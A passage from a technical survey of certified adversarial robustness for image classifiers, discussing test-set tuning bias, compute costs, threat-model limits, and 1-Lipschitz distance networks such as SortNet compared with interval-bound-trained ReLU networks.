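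A more serious weakness of both studies is that they chose their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At 2/255, every front from this search lay strictly below the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 almost every one did. Training on fewer images may account for part of the drop, but they conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these methods generalise. Selection also favours lucky runs. When they retrained the networks from the fronts with three random seeds, some dominated others.

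### Image size and other kinds of change

The largest benchmark in regular use reduces ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. On this benchmark, De Palma needed about four days on one GPU to train a network and about twelve days to certify it. Tuning multiplies these times. On TinyImageNet, the Pareto search took around 1,500 hours for each of three methods before any complete verification. Kaulen and colleagues worry that this limits the field to groups with large computing resources, and they would prefer training methods whose networks take little computation to verify.

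All of these results also concern perturbations with a separate limit on each pixel. Boxes suit this limit well but fit others badly. For example, an attacker who may change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1, a common radius in work on that threat model, could turn any one pixel from black to white. The smallest box that covers all the allowed changes includes every possible image, so its bounds prove nothing. Mao and colleagues know of no deterministic training method for such limits that works at the scale of CNN7.

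In tests on images with ordinary corruptions, certified training helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but the networks did worse than standard ones when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed. Such a change can move every pixel by much more than ε, which the certificate does not cover.

### 1-Lipschitz networks at 8/255

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracies come from a different kind of network, called 1-Lipschitz, which here means that changing every pixel by at most ε changes no logit by more than ε. An attacker can lower the correct class's logit by at most ε and raise another class's by at most ε, so the attack cannot change the prediction if the correct logit leads all others by more than 2ε (about 0.063 at 8/255). Checking this lead takes one forward pass, with no branch and bound.

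One way to build such a network is to replace the usual neuron with a distance:

$$y = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b.$$

If each input moves by at most ε, each difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest of them. Stacking layers of these neurons preserves this bound. Limiting the weights of ordinary neurons would also make a network 1-Lipschitz, but *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that networks built this way cannot compute basic logical operations such as "or", even on two inputs and with any activation function. Distance neurons can compute these operations because they can compute a maximum.

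The same work introduces SortNet, whose neurons sort their shifted inputs and take a weighted sum of the sorted values, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Distance neurons are a special case. Sorting is slow, so the practical version uses weights that shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. The weighted sum then equals the average maximum after randomly setting inputs to zero, so training can replace the sort with one random draw.

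The table compares SortNet's certified accuracy with that of strong ReLU networks trained on interval bounds.

| Setting | SortNet | ReLU network | Training of the ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.1% | 98.5% | TAPS |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.4% | 94.0% | IBP |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.9% | 65.2% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.4% | 35.8% | AD-CERT |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.2% | 30.7% | MTL-IBP |
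| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255 | 9.5% | 14.1% | CC-Dist |

When SortNet appeared, it led at both CIFAR-10 radii among methods that could be certified in reasonable time. This suggested that designing better Lipschitz networks was more promising than improving bounds. Newer training methods now lead SortNet by 8 points at 2/255 but trail it by almost 5 points at 8/255.

The design alone does not explain the lead at 8/255. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) lists two earlier results for distance networks at this radius, one with 56.8% clean and 33.3% certified accuracy and the other with 50.8% and 35.4%. Both are close to what Kaulen and colleagues later got from carefully tuned ReLU networks. At 16/255, a distance network with improved training beat IBP on both measures, with 48.5% clean and 29.0% certified accuracy compared with 36.7% and 24.5%.

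Nobody has explained why 1-Lipschitz networks do better on CIFAR-10 at large radii but not on MNIST at 0.3. De Palma suspects the cause is a limitation of ReLU networks, and notes that extra generated training images improve 1-Lipschitz networks further. These networks can also be combined with interval bounds. For TinyImageNet and the reduced ImageNet, SortNet supplies only the lower layers, and interval bounds certify a small ReLU network on top.
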